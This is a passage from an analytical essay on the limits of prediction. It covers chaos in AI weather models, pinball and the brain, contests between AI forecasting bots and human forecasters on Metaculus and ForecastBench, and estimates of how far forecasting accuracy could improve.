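If AI models forecast so well, we might hope to use them to find the limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tried this with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei. They ran five forecasts from versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the starting state. They then used the variance to measure how far the winds in the forecasts spread apart.

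The variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours in a physical model called ICON, but only about threefold in three days in Pangu-Weather. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, there would be no fixed limit on how far ahead it could be predicted, because each improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by as much time as the one before.

Their 2026 study extended the test to six AI models. Pangu-Weather again showed no rapid growth, and neither did Aurora. Some of the others did, but the cause was numerical noise. The rapid growth disappeared in two of them when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor, which wouldn't happen if it came from the physics of storms. In ICON, rapid growth appeared in regions of heavy rain, as theory predicts. Reducing the starting errors to about a tenth of today's level steadily lengthened ICON's forecasts, but further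 reductions helped less and less. The horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, by which time the variance had reached a quarter of its maximum.

Chen and colleagues tested four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small features to large ones, as they should. But in three of the models, the small features differed between forecasts about as much as they could from the start, so the experiment could hardly show rapid growth. In the fourth, NeuralGCM, the small features started out much more alike, but the differences did not grow as expected.

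Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that AI models both forecast well and miss the rapid error growth because their training data leave out small, fast motions. The networks learn the average effect of those motions on larger weather systems, but not the errors that come with them. To test this, the researchers trained 12 networks of identical design on a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, varying how complete the training data were. The network with the least complete data predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately than the one with the most complete data, but only networks with complete or nearly complete data showed rapid error growth.

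Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, while the version that steps one hour at a time made them only up to 2.0 days ahead. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a network that takes 24 times as many steps has more chances to add its own errors.

These results suggest that a superintelligent reasoner wouldn't need to simulate every cloud to forecast large weather systems well, and might do worse if it tried. They also mean that when errors grow slowly in an AI model, this is only weak evidence that the real atmosphere is more predictable than physicists think.

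### Forecasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states from which the forecast would stay close to what actually happened, rather than adding small errors and watching them grow. For each date, they ran a forecast with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and compared it with the recorded weather. They then calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error and adjusted those numbers slightly. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

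They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and on average it reduced the error at ten days by 86%. The worst case improved by 77%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, they adjusted the starting states to fit 32 days of weather. These forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at five days, and remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. Some detectable skill lasted for 33 days.

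Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that suitable starting states exist. They argue that if errors in small features always ruined a forecast within two weeks, a model without those features should not be able to follow the real weather for a month from any starting state. They suggest that small features may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought.

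One objection is that hindsight can make almost anything look predictable. Someone who knows the results of 20 coin tosses can try a few million starting numbers in a random-number generator and will probably find one that reproduces all 20, but that number won't help them predict the next toss.

Vonich and Hakim have some answers to this. Their method never failed, and the adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. For the longest forecasts, they had to match about 60 times as many numbers as they adjusted. On average, the adjustments also strengthened air circulation in the tropics, which weather-balloon measurements suggest the original data had underestimated. But when Pangu-Weather started from the adjusted states, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the difference may come from the two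 models using different inputs, but the rest suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults.

They investigated this in a second study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), where they also tried leaving the starting state alone and making small changes to GraphCast itself. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state reduced the error by 79%, and adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

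They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the benefit to GraphCast fell from 79% to 31%, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original improvement was apparently specific to GraphCast. In a last experiment, they changed the model separately for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error by 87%, but a method with that much freedom may have fitted the known outcome. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less certain that their month-long forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit.

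*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. It proposes that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere, while slow patterns such as planet-sized waves remain predictable for longer. This fits the horizon formula, since a pattern with a smaller $\lambda$ has a longer horizon. It would also fit GraphCast's coarse grid, which leaves out small features. But if the month-long forecasts depend partly on compensating for GraphCast's faults, they can't show how long the slow patterns remain predictable.

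Selz and Craig consider physical models more reliable on this question. That seems right for now, because physical models reproduce the rapid growth of small errors in storms and most AI models don't. Roughly two weeks is still the best-supported estimate of the limit for detailed forecasts, though it could be wrong by days, or by more for the largest weather patterns. Nobody has yet found a suitable starting state without first seeing the weather that followed.

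### A low ceiling on some questions

Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson mostly disputed what follows from the mathematics. One complained that the post conflates the claim that a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient with the claim that it wouldn't be far ahead of humans. This reader imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. It would not be omniscient, but it would have an enormous lead over us.

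A later essay, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could still achieve a lot even though plans require predictions and chaos is common. If those two facts were enough to prevent it, they would prevent humans from achieving much too. Anyone who thinks chaos would hold back a superintelligence but not humans would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities in the world, leaving little except chaos for a better mind to find. According to the essay, there is no good reason to believe that.

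These replies are persuasive against anyone who thinks chaos makes a superintelligence harmless or impossible, but both are consistent with Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that the best possible accuracy for some particular predictions is low.

Even for a chaotic system, the limit on prediction depends on the question. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not. If it rains on 30% of April days in some town, a forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain for 20 April a year in advance. These forecasts would be calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.21. Nobody could get a much lower score a year ahead without finding something that makes one April wetter than another, such as a slow change in the ocean.

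Some systems don't allow even this. Their statistics may change unpredictably over time, or they may settle into one of several patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

### Steering instead of predicting

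Professional pinball players score highly even though they can't predict a dozen bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the board. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way, and that only a fool gets into situations that require genius when avoiding them would work as well. Similarly, people put roofs on their houses so that they don't need to know months ahead which days will be wet.

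An agent can also control a chaotic system directly. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another, normally swings chaotically, but shaking its support very fast can hold it upright. One reader described chaotic systems as "steerable", because a small push can have a large effect later. Another objected that an agent can control a system only as far as the agent can predict it.

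The objection is correct for an agent that pushes only once, but an agent that keeps watching needs to predict only as far as its next correction. Suppose a camera locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and a magnet under the board can nudge it just as precisely. Without the magnet, the player can predict the ball's path for only about three bounces. If the magnet corrects the path after every bounce, the error grows to about half a millimetre and then shrinks back to a tenth each time, so the player can keep the ball bouncing between the disks indefinitely on a chosen path.

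This makes control a good substitute for prediction when an agent can act quickly and often enough. It doesn't help with a storm that nobody can influence, and it usually stops working when the agent loses contact with the system. Control is also harder against opponents, who can counter each push or make their own choices at random.

### Whether chaos in the brain makes people unpredictable

Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, because it couldn't always predict how they would respond. Their evidence is that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically. But the same neurons can also behave non-chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies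 atomic-scale differences into differences in behaviour. Without knowing how fast small differences grow in the whole brain, we can't use the horizon formula to calculate whether a person becomes unpredictable after a second or a year.

Chaotic parts can also produce predictable behaviour. Almost everyone who hears their own name will look up, whatever their individual neurons are doing. One reader argued that the brain's useful achievements, such as getting people to the Moon, must come from processes that work reliably. Chaos might supply some random variation, but a random-number generator could do that too.

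This reply is also relevant to the claim that chaos would make it very hard to copy a brain onto a computer. Heninger and Johnson say that if neurons are chaotic, a simplified model of each neuron may not be good enough, and the copy might have to include individual proteins or even atoms. That detail would matter for predicting exactly what a particular person will think next Tuesday, but it matters less for building a mind that thinks in the same general way, which needn't have the same thoughts at the same moments. Similarly, AI weather models forecast large weather systems well although they leave out the chaotic motions inside clouds.

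Chaos probably does limit very detailed predictions of people, such as the exact words someone will say in a conversation next month. Manipulation rarely needs such predictions. An advertiser who knows that a message persuades 5% of viewers can profit without knowing which ones. A skilled persuader can watch how someone reacts and adjust the next sentence, much as the magnet corrects the ball. One reader pointed out that many people already manipulate others very well. Another found it somewhat reassuring that a manipulator has to keep making corrections, because a person might then escape much of its influence by breaking off contact for a while.

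## AI systems and expert human forecasters on the same questions

Most of the events that people pay forecasters to predict, such as elections, wars and company results, follow no known equations, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for them as Heninger did for pinball. To find out whether a machine predicts them better than people, we have to ask both the same questions and wait for the outcomes. Since 2024, several organisations have run such contests between expert forecasters and forecasting bots, which are language models that give probabilities for future events, usually by using search tools and combining several runs.

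### How a forecasting bot works

One contest question from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March 2026. Metaculus also runs simple bots of its own for comparison. Each bot searches the news and puts what it finds into a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes instructions to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about, along with a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model then gives a probability. The bot does this five times and submits a combined figure.

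The best bots use more steps. Cassi AI's system, for example, first generates sub-questions and search queries. For the OpenAI question, the sub-questions might include whether the company had hired banks, or how long similar companies took to file. The system then discards old or irrelevant search results. Several models make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

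Search gives the model information about events after its training ended. In a live test of a bot called AIA Forecaster, removing search made its Brier score 3.6 times as high. The choice of search service seems to matter much less. Metaculus gave one model eleven search setups in Spring 2026 and found no clear winner. In an earlier survey of bot-makers, prizewinners used an average of 1.75 sources and the others used one, though careful bot-makers may use more sources and also do other things better.

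Sub-questions let a bot decide what to look for next based on what it has just found. AIA Forecaster did better when it searched this way than when it ran all its searches at once. Sub-questions can also prompt a bot to work out how often similar events have happened. In the same survey, 40% of the top 15 prizewinners said their bots did this rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half.

Running a model several times on the same question helps because its probability can change from run to run. Averaging the runs removes some of that noise, as it does with people's forecasts. Averaging helps more when the runs make different mistakes, so many bot-makers combine models from different companies. In Spring 2026, a combination of a few of the best bots trailed human experts by less than half as much as the best single bot did.

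The last step is recalibration, which corrects a consistent tendency to be too cautious or too confident. A common method adjusts the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the bot's probability and $p'$ is the corrected one. The bot-maker chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the bot's past forecasts. If those forecasts were too close to 50%, $b$ will be above 1. With $a=0$ and $b=1.5$, 70% becomes 78%. When Metaculus tried this on bots' forecasts from early 2025, it improved their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Recalibration removes bias but doesn't add information that the bot lacked.

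These steps have become more valuable as models have improved. In mid-2025, a simple Metaculus bot came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best simple bot came 18th out of 173.

Longer reasoning also helps. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned longer scored better in all eight pairs. If longer reasoning made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 256 tries, though the true chance is higher because all the pairs answered the same questions. The result is direct evidence that more thought about similar data can improve predictions of world events.

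### Six contests between bots and Pros

Many early claims that bots had matched the best humans relied on events that had already happened, which is risky because the model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search may turn up an article written afterwards. In 2024, Long Phan and colleagues tested a bot on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. Its Brier score was 0.093, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.095, but the researchers had recalibrated only the bot's forecasts. Without recalibration, the bot scored 0.100, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce its lead over the crowd.

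Metaculus avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Its FutureEval contests compare bots with Pro forecasters, whom it selects for accuracy and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In Spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 scored questions in the bot tournament. Metaculus picked these 99 largely at random. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

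The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. If Metaculus had chosen them by their results on the shared questions, it would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it $b$ and the Pros gave it $h$, the bots score

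$$100\ln\frac{b}{h}.$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened, the bots would score about −20 for giving it 49% and about −1.25 for giving it 59.25%.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
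| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The bots did not clearly improve relative to the Pros over the first four contests. The gap then almost closed between the mid-2025 and Spring 2026 contests. The confidence intervals for those two contests don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the change. Newer models are a likely cause. The ten best-placed bot-makers who answered the Spring survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

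*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the Summer figures and reports a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. The approximate interval in the table uses the margin of error implied by the p-value, about six points either way. The improvement since Spring is much too small to distinguish from luck.

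In Spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numeric questions, though there were only 27 of those.

Individual Pros do well against individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in Spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten did so in Summer. Luck should favour the bots, since 274 of them took part in Summer and any one could have done well by chance. However, a Pro who has read nine colleagues' forecasts isn't really working alone. The bots had no such discussion, and pooling their forecasts doesn't replace it, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten bots.

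### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have sometimes placed above nearly all the humans in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions each season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans came first and second in the Spring 2026 Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, while the Summer Cup was still running, a bot named laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup closes on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

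Those August standings appear in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Robert de Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, but he calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict tests. Rankings also depend on how many questions an entrant answers. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring Cup, and was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Much of its advantage over the other thousand or so entrants came from answering more questions.

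Persistence and speed give AI systems an advantage. De Neufville says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. De Neufville used to think that human judgment would keep people ahead, but he now suspects that people often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take them too long. He says the bots still have faults, including overconfidence, misapplying probability and failing to read some web pages.

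### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are often about one-off events.

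In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for the hypothesis of equal accuracy were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because a small or noisy sample can also produce high p-values. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, a first for an AI system, according to the institute.

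Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered different questions since. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions. For a market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters averaged 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market price averaged 0.100. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.017, compared with −0.022 for Cassi.

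Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compares steadily improving machines with two-year-old forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated them. The Good Judgment Project found that teams do better than individuals. An earlier company post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in little time. About eight of them answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16.

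These are good reasons to think the 2024 figures understate what superforecasters can do. But the score already uses the median of a small group, so it includes part of the benefit of a crowd. Much of the objection also doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because their Pros make fresh forecasts and discuss them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros had led every contest "by a large margin", but the margin had almost disappeared in the Spring and Summer results, which came out later.

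Good Judgment also objects to the benchmark's questions because developers now know which datasets they come from and can tune their systems to those datasets. It adds that even some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, depend on well-kept statistics. The company says its clients ask about newer and less clearly defined problems, and that it hasn't found language models to match superforecasters on them. That may be true, but the company also says its sample is small.

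The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded several of these points in its announcement. It warned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and it said the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. When Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance", his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July announcement.

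### Beating the market price

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that a system can score well by copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and that price is usually a decent forecast. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. On 26 of 122 questions, the model simply repeated the price.

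*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, proposes marking on the ForecastBench leaderboard the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. The analysis uses the benchmark's public data and scoring rule and links to the code. On ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, this "copier line" was at 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries were at or below the line.

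The institute also runs some basic models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. The typical score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, slightly lower than the models would have scored by copying the price. These basic models couldn't search for news, so the experiment doesn't show how a full forecasting bot would do without the price.

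Dominus then tested each of 527 forecasters against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, with enough forecasters, some will beat the market by luck. Dominus estimates that about two of the entries that could plausibly be level with the market would appear to beat it by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that appeared to beat it.

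The test compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due. Dominus mistakenly describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown, which was ten days older and less accurate. Its average Brier score was 0.084, against 0.077 for the newer price. A forecaster who copied the older price could therefore fail the test, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw. The newer price is a fair standard for systems that can look it up, as many entrants can, but a harsh one for models without search.

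The correction may understate the evidence for the two exceptions. Dominus argues that their results can be considered separately because other people had already singled both out. The p-values are then 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human standard from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already doing well on these market questions, so its p-value probably overstates the evidence.

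In April, the superforecasters' index on the leaderboard's market questions was 80.3 and the nearest AI system's was 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their index had fallen to 75.6. According to the analysis, it fell because the index includes the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen. Only scores from the same date are comparable, so the difference between an AI system's April and August scores doesn't measure how much AI systems have improved.

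People can sometimes improve on market prices, which are a demanding standard. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket averaged 0.101, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. About two fifths of the first gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket's price implied 43%. Results in different states also tend to move together, so the 16 races provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would. The comparison included no AI system.

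The *Financial Times* tested an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market and the superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. According to its explanations, the AI system relied heavily on market prices, which would explain why it matched the market. The test can cover no more than about 14 decisions, because the Federal Reserve sets rates only eight times a year.

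### How large a lead the results allow

Bots' clearest advantage over experts so far is that they are cheaper and faster. In autumn 2025, the best bot-makers spent about $1.40 per question on computing. Alexander says hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot can therefore give usable probabilities for thousands of questions that nobody would pay experts to consider.

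He also points out that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Answering these is closer to explaining, and the answers are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened if the other party had won.

The Metaculus contests limit how far ahead of the Pros the bots could be on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. At the end of the Spring interval most favourable to the bots, they lead by 2.4 points. If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened, that lead would mean the bots gave it 61.4%. The wider Summer interval allows about 64%. Both intervals include near parity and a small lead for either side, but exclude a bot lead as large as the Pros' 20-point lead in mid-2025.

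## How far prediction could go beyond the best human forecasters

Bots and Pros performed almost equally well in the Summer 2026 contest that Wilson reported. If the bots keep improving, whether they end up far ahead of the best people or only slightly ahead depends on how close those people already are to the highest accuracy possible.

### Two expectations for the next few years

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves expects the accuracy of AI forecasters to level off. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he says most predictions people care about are about as hard as forecasting next month's weather. He gives the example of a game between two top sports teams, where knowing which team is at home improves a forecast a little and studying the star players improves it even less. He doubts that even a superintelligence could do much better than giving the stronger team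 a 60% chance.

He adds in a footnote that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence", because he is discussing the AI systems of the next couple of years. He would not need this exception if the remaining uncertainty were pure chance, so he leaves open how much of it is irreducible.

The essayist Scott Alexander puts about 70% on AI going far beyond top humans. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he says he doesn't expect miracles but thinks ordinary gains could add up to a large lead. He also thinks some questions depend very little on chance. For example, someone who fully understood AI and economics might know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He is surely right that the limit on prediction differs from one question to another, but his claim about jobs seems too strong, since the answer also depends on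 wars and laws that nobody can foresee today.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted, much as Reeves did, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They think forecasting has a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to that limit.

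They admit that it's unclear how much to allow for people's poor calibration. This matters a great deal because Satopää and colleagues estimated that noise and bias account for about three quarters of the gap between ordinary forecasters and a perfect score. Trained teams have less of both, but any that remains comes from human limits rather than from the events themselves.

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting but not with the theory behind it. They think AI can far surpass people in only a few fields, such as chess. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things and regards forecasting as an exception. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. An AI that couldn't beat people at Candy Land might still be far better than them at everything else.

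### Markets against very simple models

Reeves's view draws on *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel et al., 2010), a study he wrote with colleagues at Yahoo. It compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models, using more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

The baseline for football gave the home team a 58% chance in every game. The simple model started from that 58% and added half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins in their last 16 games. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team 58% plus 12.5%, or about 70%. The baseball model worked the same way. For films, the baseline always predicted average revenue, while the model used the number of screens and the number of web searches for the film in the week before it opened.

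The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For probability forecasts, this is the square root of the average Brier score.

| What they predicted | Market | Simple model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: final margin, in points | 13.3 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Football: chance of a home win | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Baseball: chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
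| Films: logarithm of revenue | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.90 |

The markets' errors were about 3% smaller than the simple model's for football margins and 6% smaller for films, and the two tied on baseball. Even a weekly poll of 100 internet users, who earned three cents per prediction whether or not they were right, did about as well as the simple football model. The researchers concluded that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

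Alexander points out that the football result looks much larger from another angle. Knowing the two teams' records reduces the baseline's error by 0.8 points, and the market reduces it by another 0.4. The market therefore adds half as much again as knowing which teams are playing and how good they are. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

Both descriptions are accurate, and choosing between them requires knowing the lowest possible error, which the study doesn't measure. If it were 13.2 points, the market would already have made 92% of the possible improvement on the baseline, but if it were 10 points, only 27%.

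It does include one test for information that bettors had missed. The test adjusted the market's football predictions to remove any consistent bias for or against particular teams. The error stayed at 13.3 points, so the market had no obvious bias of this kind. But the test could not detect other mistakes, such as those about injuries or tactics.

Alexander also objects that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict, using salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched so that people will keep watching. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the two markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points, still only slightly better than the simple model's 13.5.

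Alexander replies that world events are easier to predict than football. The football market's Brier score is only 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while the Metaculus Pros' score is 0.13 better. This is good evidence against applying the football limit to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that geopolitics leaves more room for improvement. The Pros' average score would be about 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the football market, so a perfect forecaster would improve less on the Pros than on the football market.

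His defence of the film market, that a 6% improvement on a logarithmic scale already sounds pretty good, is weaker. In dollars, the market was typically off by a factor of 1.92 and the simple model by a factor of 1.99. If both predicted $50 million, the typical range would be about $26 million to $96 million for the market and $25 million to $100 million for the model. The baseline was typically off by a factor of 6.7, so two easily obtained numbers accounted for nearly all of the market's improvement over it.

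Four leading AI systems did not beat the betting market in predicting the 2026 football World Cup. Ding, Guo and Xu asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to predict all 104 matches (*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, 2026). Their Brier scores added the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss. Lower scores are better, and giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667. The betting market scored 0.469 and the best model scored 0.471.

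That small difference could easily be chance. The near tie is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because the models could search for the betting odds and their probabilities correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. The market's own forecasts may also have had room to improve. Favourites that it gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, and someone who bet $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041. That could be luck in a single tournament, but if it wasn't, the market was below the ceiling, and so were the models that stayed close to it.

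### Three estimates of the ceiling

Alexander tries to estimate how good forecasting could get by comparing it with other advances. On his rough scale, based on Metaculus results, always saying 50% scores −20, the average human scores 0, the Pros score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. He puts the best human team, the forecasting group Samotsvety, at 40 to 50. The 50 comes from the group's own track record, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions.

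His first estimate assumes the best possible AI would beat the best humans by as much as markets beat simple models in the 2010 study, which gives a score of 56. The second assumes the AI would beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters, which gives 65.

The third estimate is based on chess. The best programs can now start a game 2.4 pawns down and still play level with top humans. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he says is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. A similar lead in forecasting would give a score of about 85.

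Alexander doesn't show every step, but simple arithmetic comes close to his figures. Reducing the root mean squared error by 6% reduces the squared error by about 12%, since $0.94^2$ is 0.88. A team at 50 is 50 points short of perfection, and removing 12% of that shortfall gives 56. The second estimate adds the 15-point gap between Samotsvety and the Pros to 50. Adding three times that gap gives 95 starting from Samotsvety or 80 starting from the Pros, and Alexander's third estimate lies between them.

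The same arithmetic gives very different results if Samotsvety's true score is 40:

| Comparison | Alexander's estimate | If the best human team scores 50 | If it scores 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 56 | 56 | 47 |
| Superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 65 | 45 |
| Chess champions to chess programs | 85 | 95 | 55 |

Much of the apparent room for improvement therefore depends on one uncertain human score. Alexander says he guessed some of the reference points with "napkin math" and relied increasingly on AI to do it.

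We also have no particular reason to expect AI to improve on people by as much as markets improved on models. In chess, both players can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so a program's lead comes entirely from choosing better moves. Chess therefore shows that the best humans can fall far short of what is possible in calculation and judgment, but not how much an election depends on facts that no forecaster has.

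To make the scores more meaningful, Alexander imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens. He says the three ideal forecasters would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

These gains look small, but they are averages over events that happen, and even an excellent forecaster sometimes leans the wrong way. Suppose the market is calibrated, so that half of the events it puts at 50% happen. A better forecaster might say 64% for half of these events and 36% for the other half, and also be calibrated. Of the events that happen, 64% would then come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the average probability given to them would be

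$$0.64\times0.64+0.36\times0.36\approx0.54.$$

The forecaster who averages 54% would therefore say about 64% or 36% each time, 14 points from the market's 50%. A forecaster who averages 62% would say about 75% or 25%. Their Brier scores would be about 0.23 and 0.19, compared with the market's 0.25. In bets at even odds, they would win an average of 0.28 and about 0.5 units per bet. A trader would consider either a very large advantage.

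On the head-to-head score that Metaculus uses, the three forecasters would lead the market by an average of about 4, 6 and 13 points on such questions. All three leads would be smaller than the Pros' 20-point lead over the bots in mid-2025. The 13-point lead is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's scale, where a score of 85 is at least 35 points above the best human team. His scale may use different units, but he doesn't give the formula that links his scores to the percentages.

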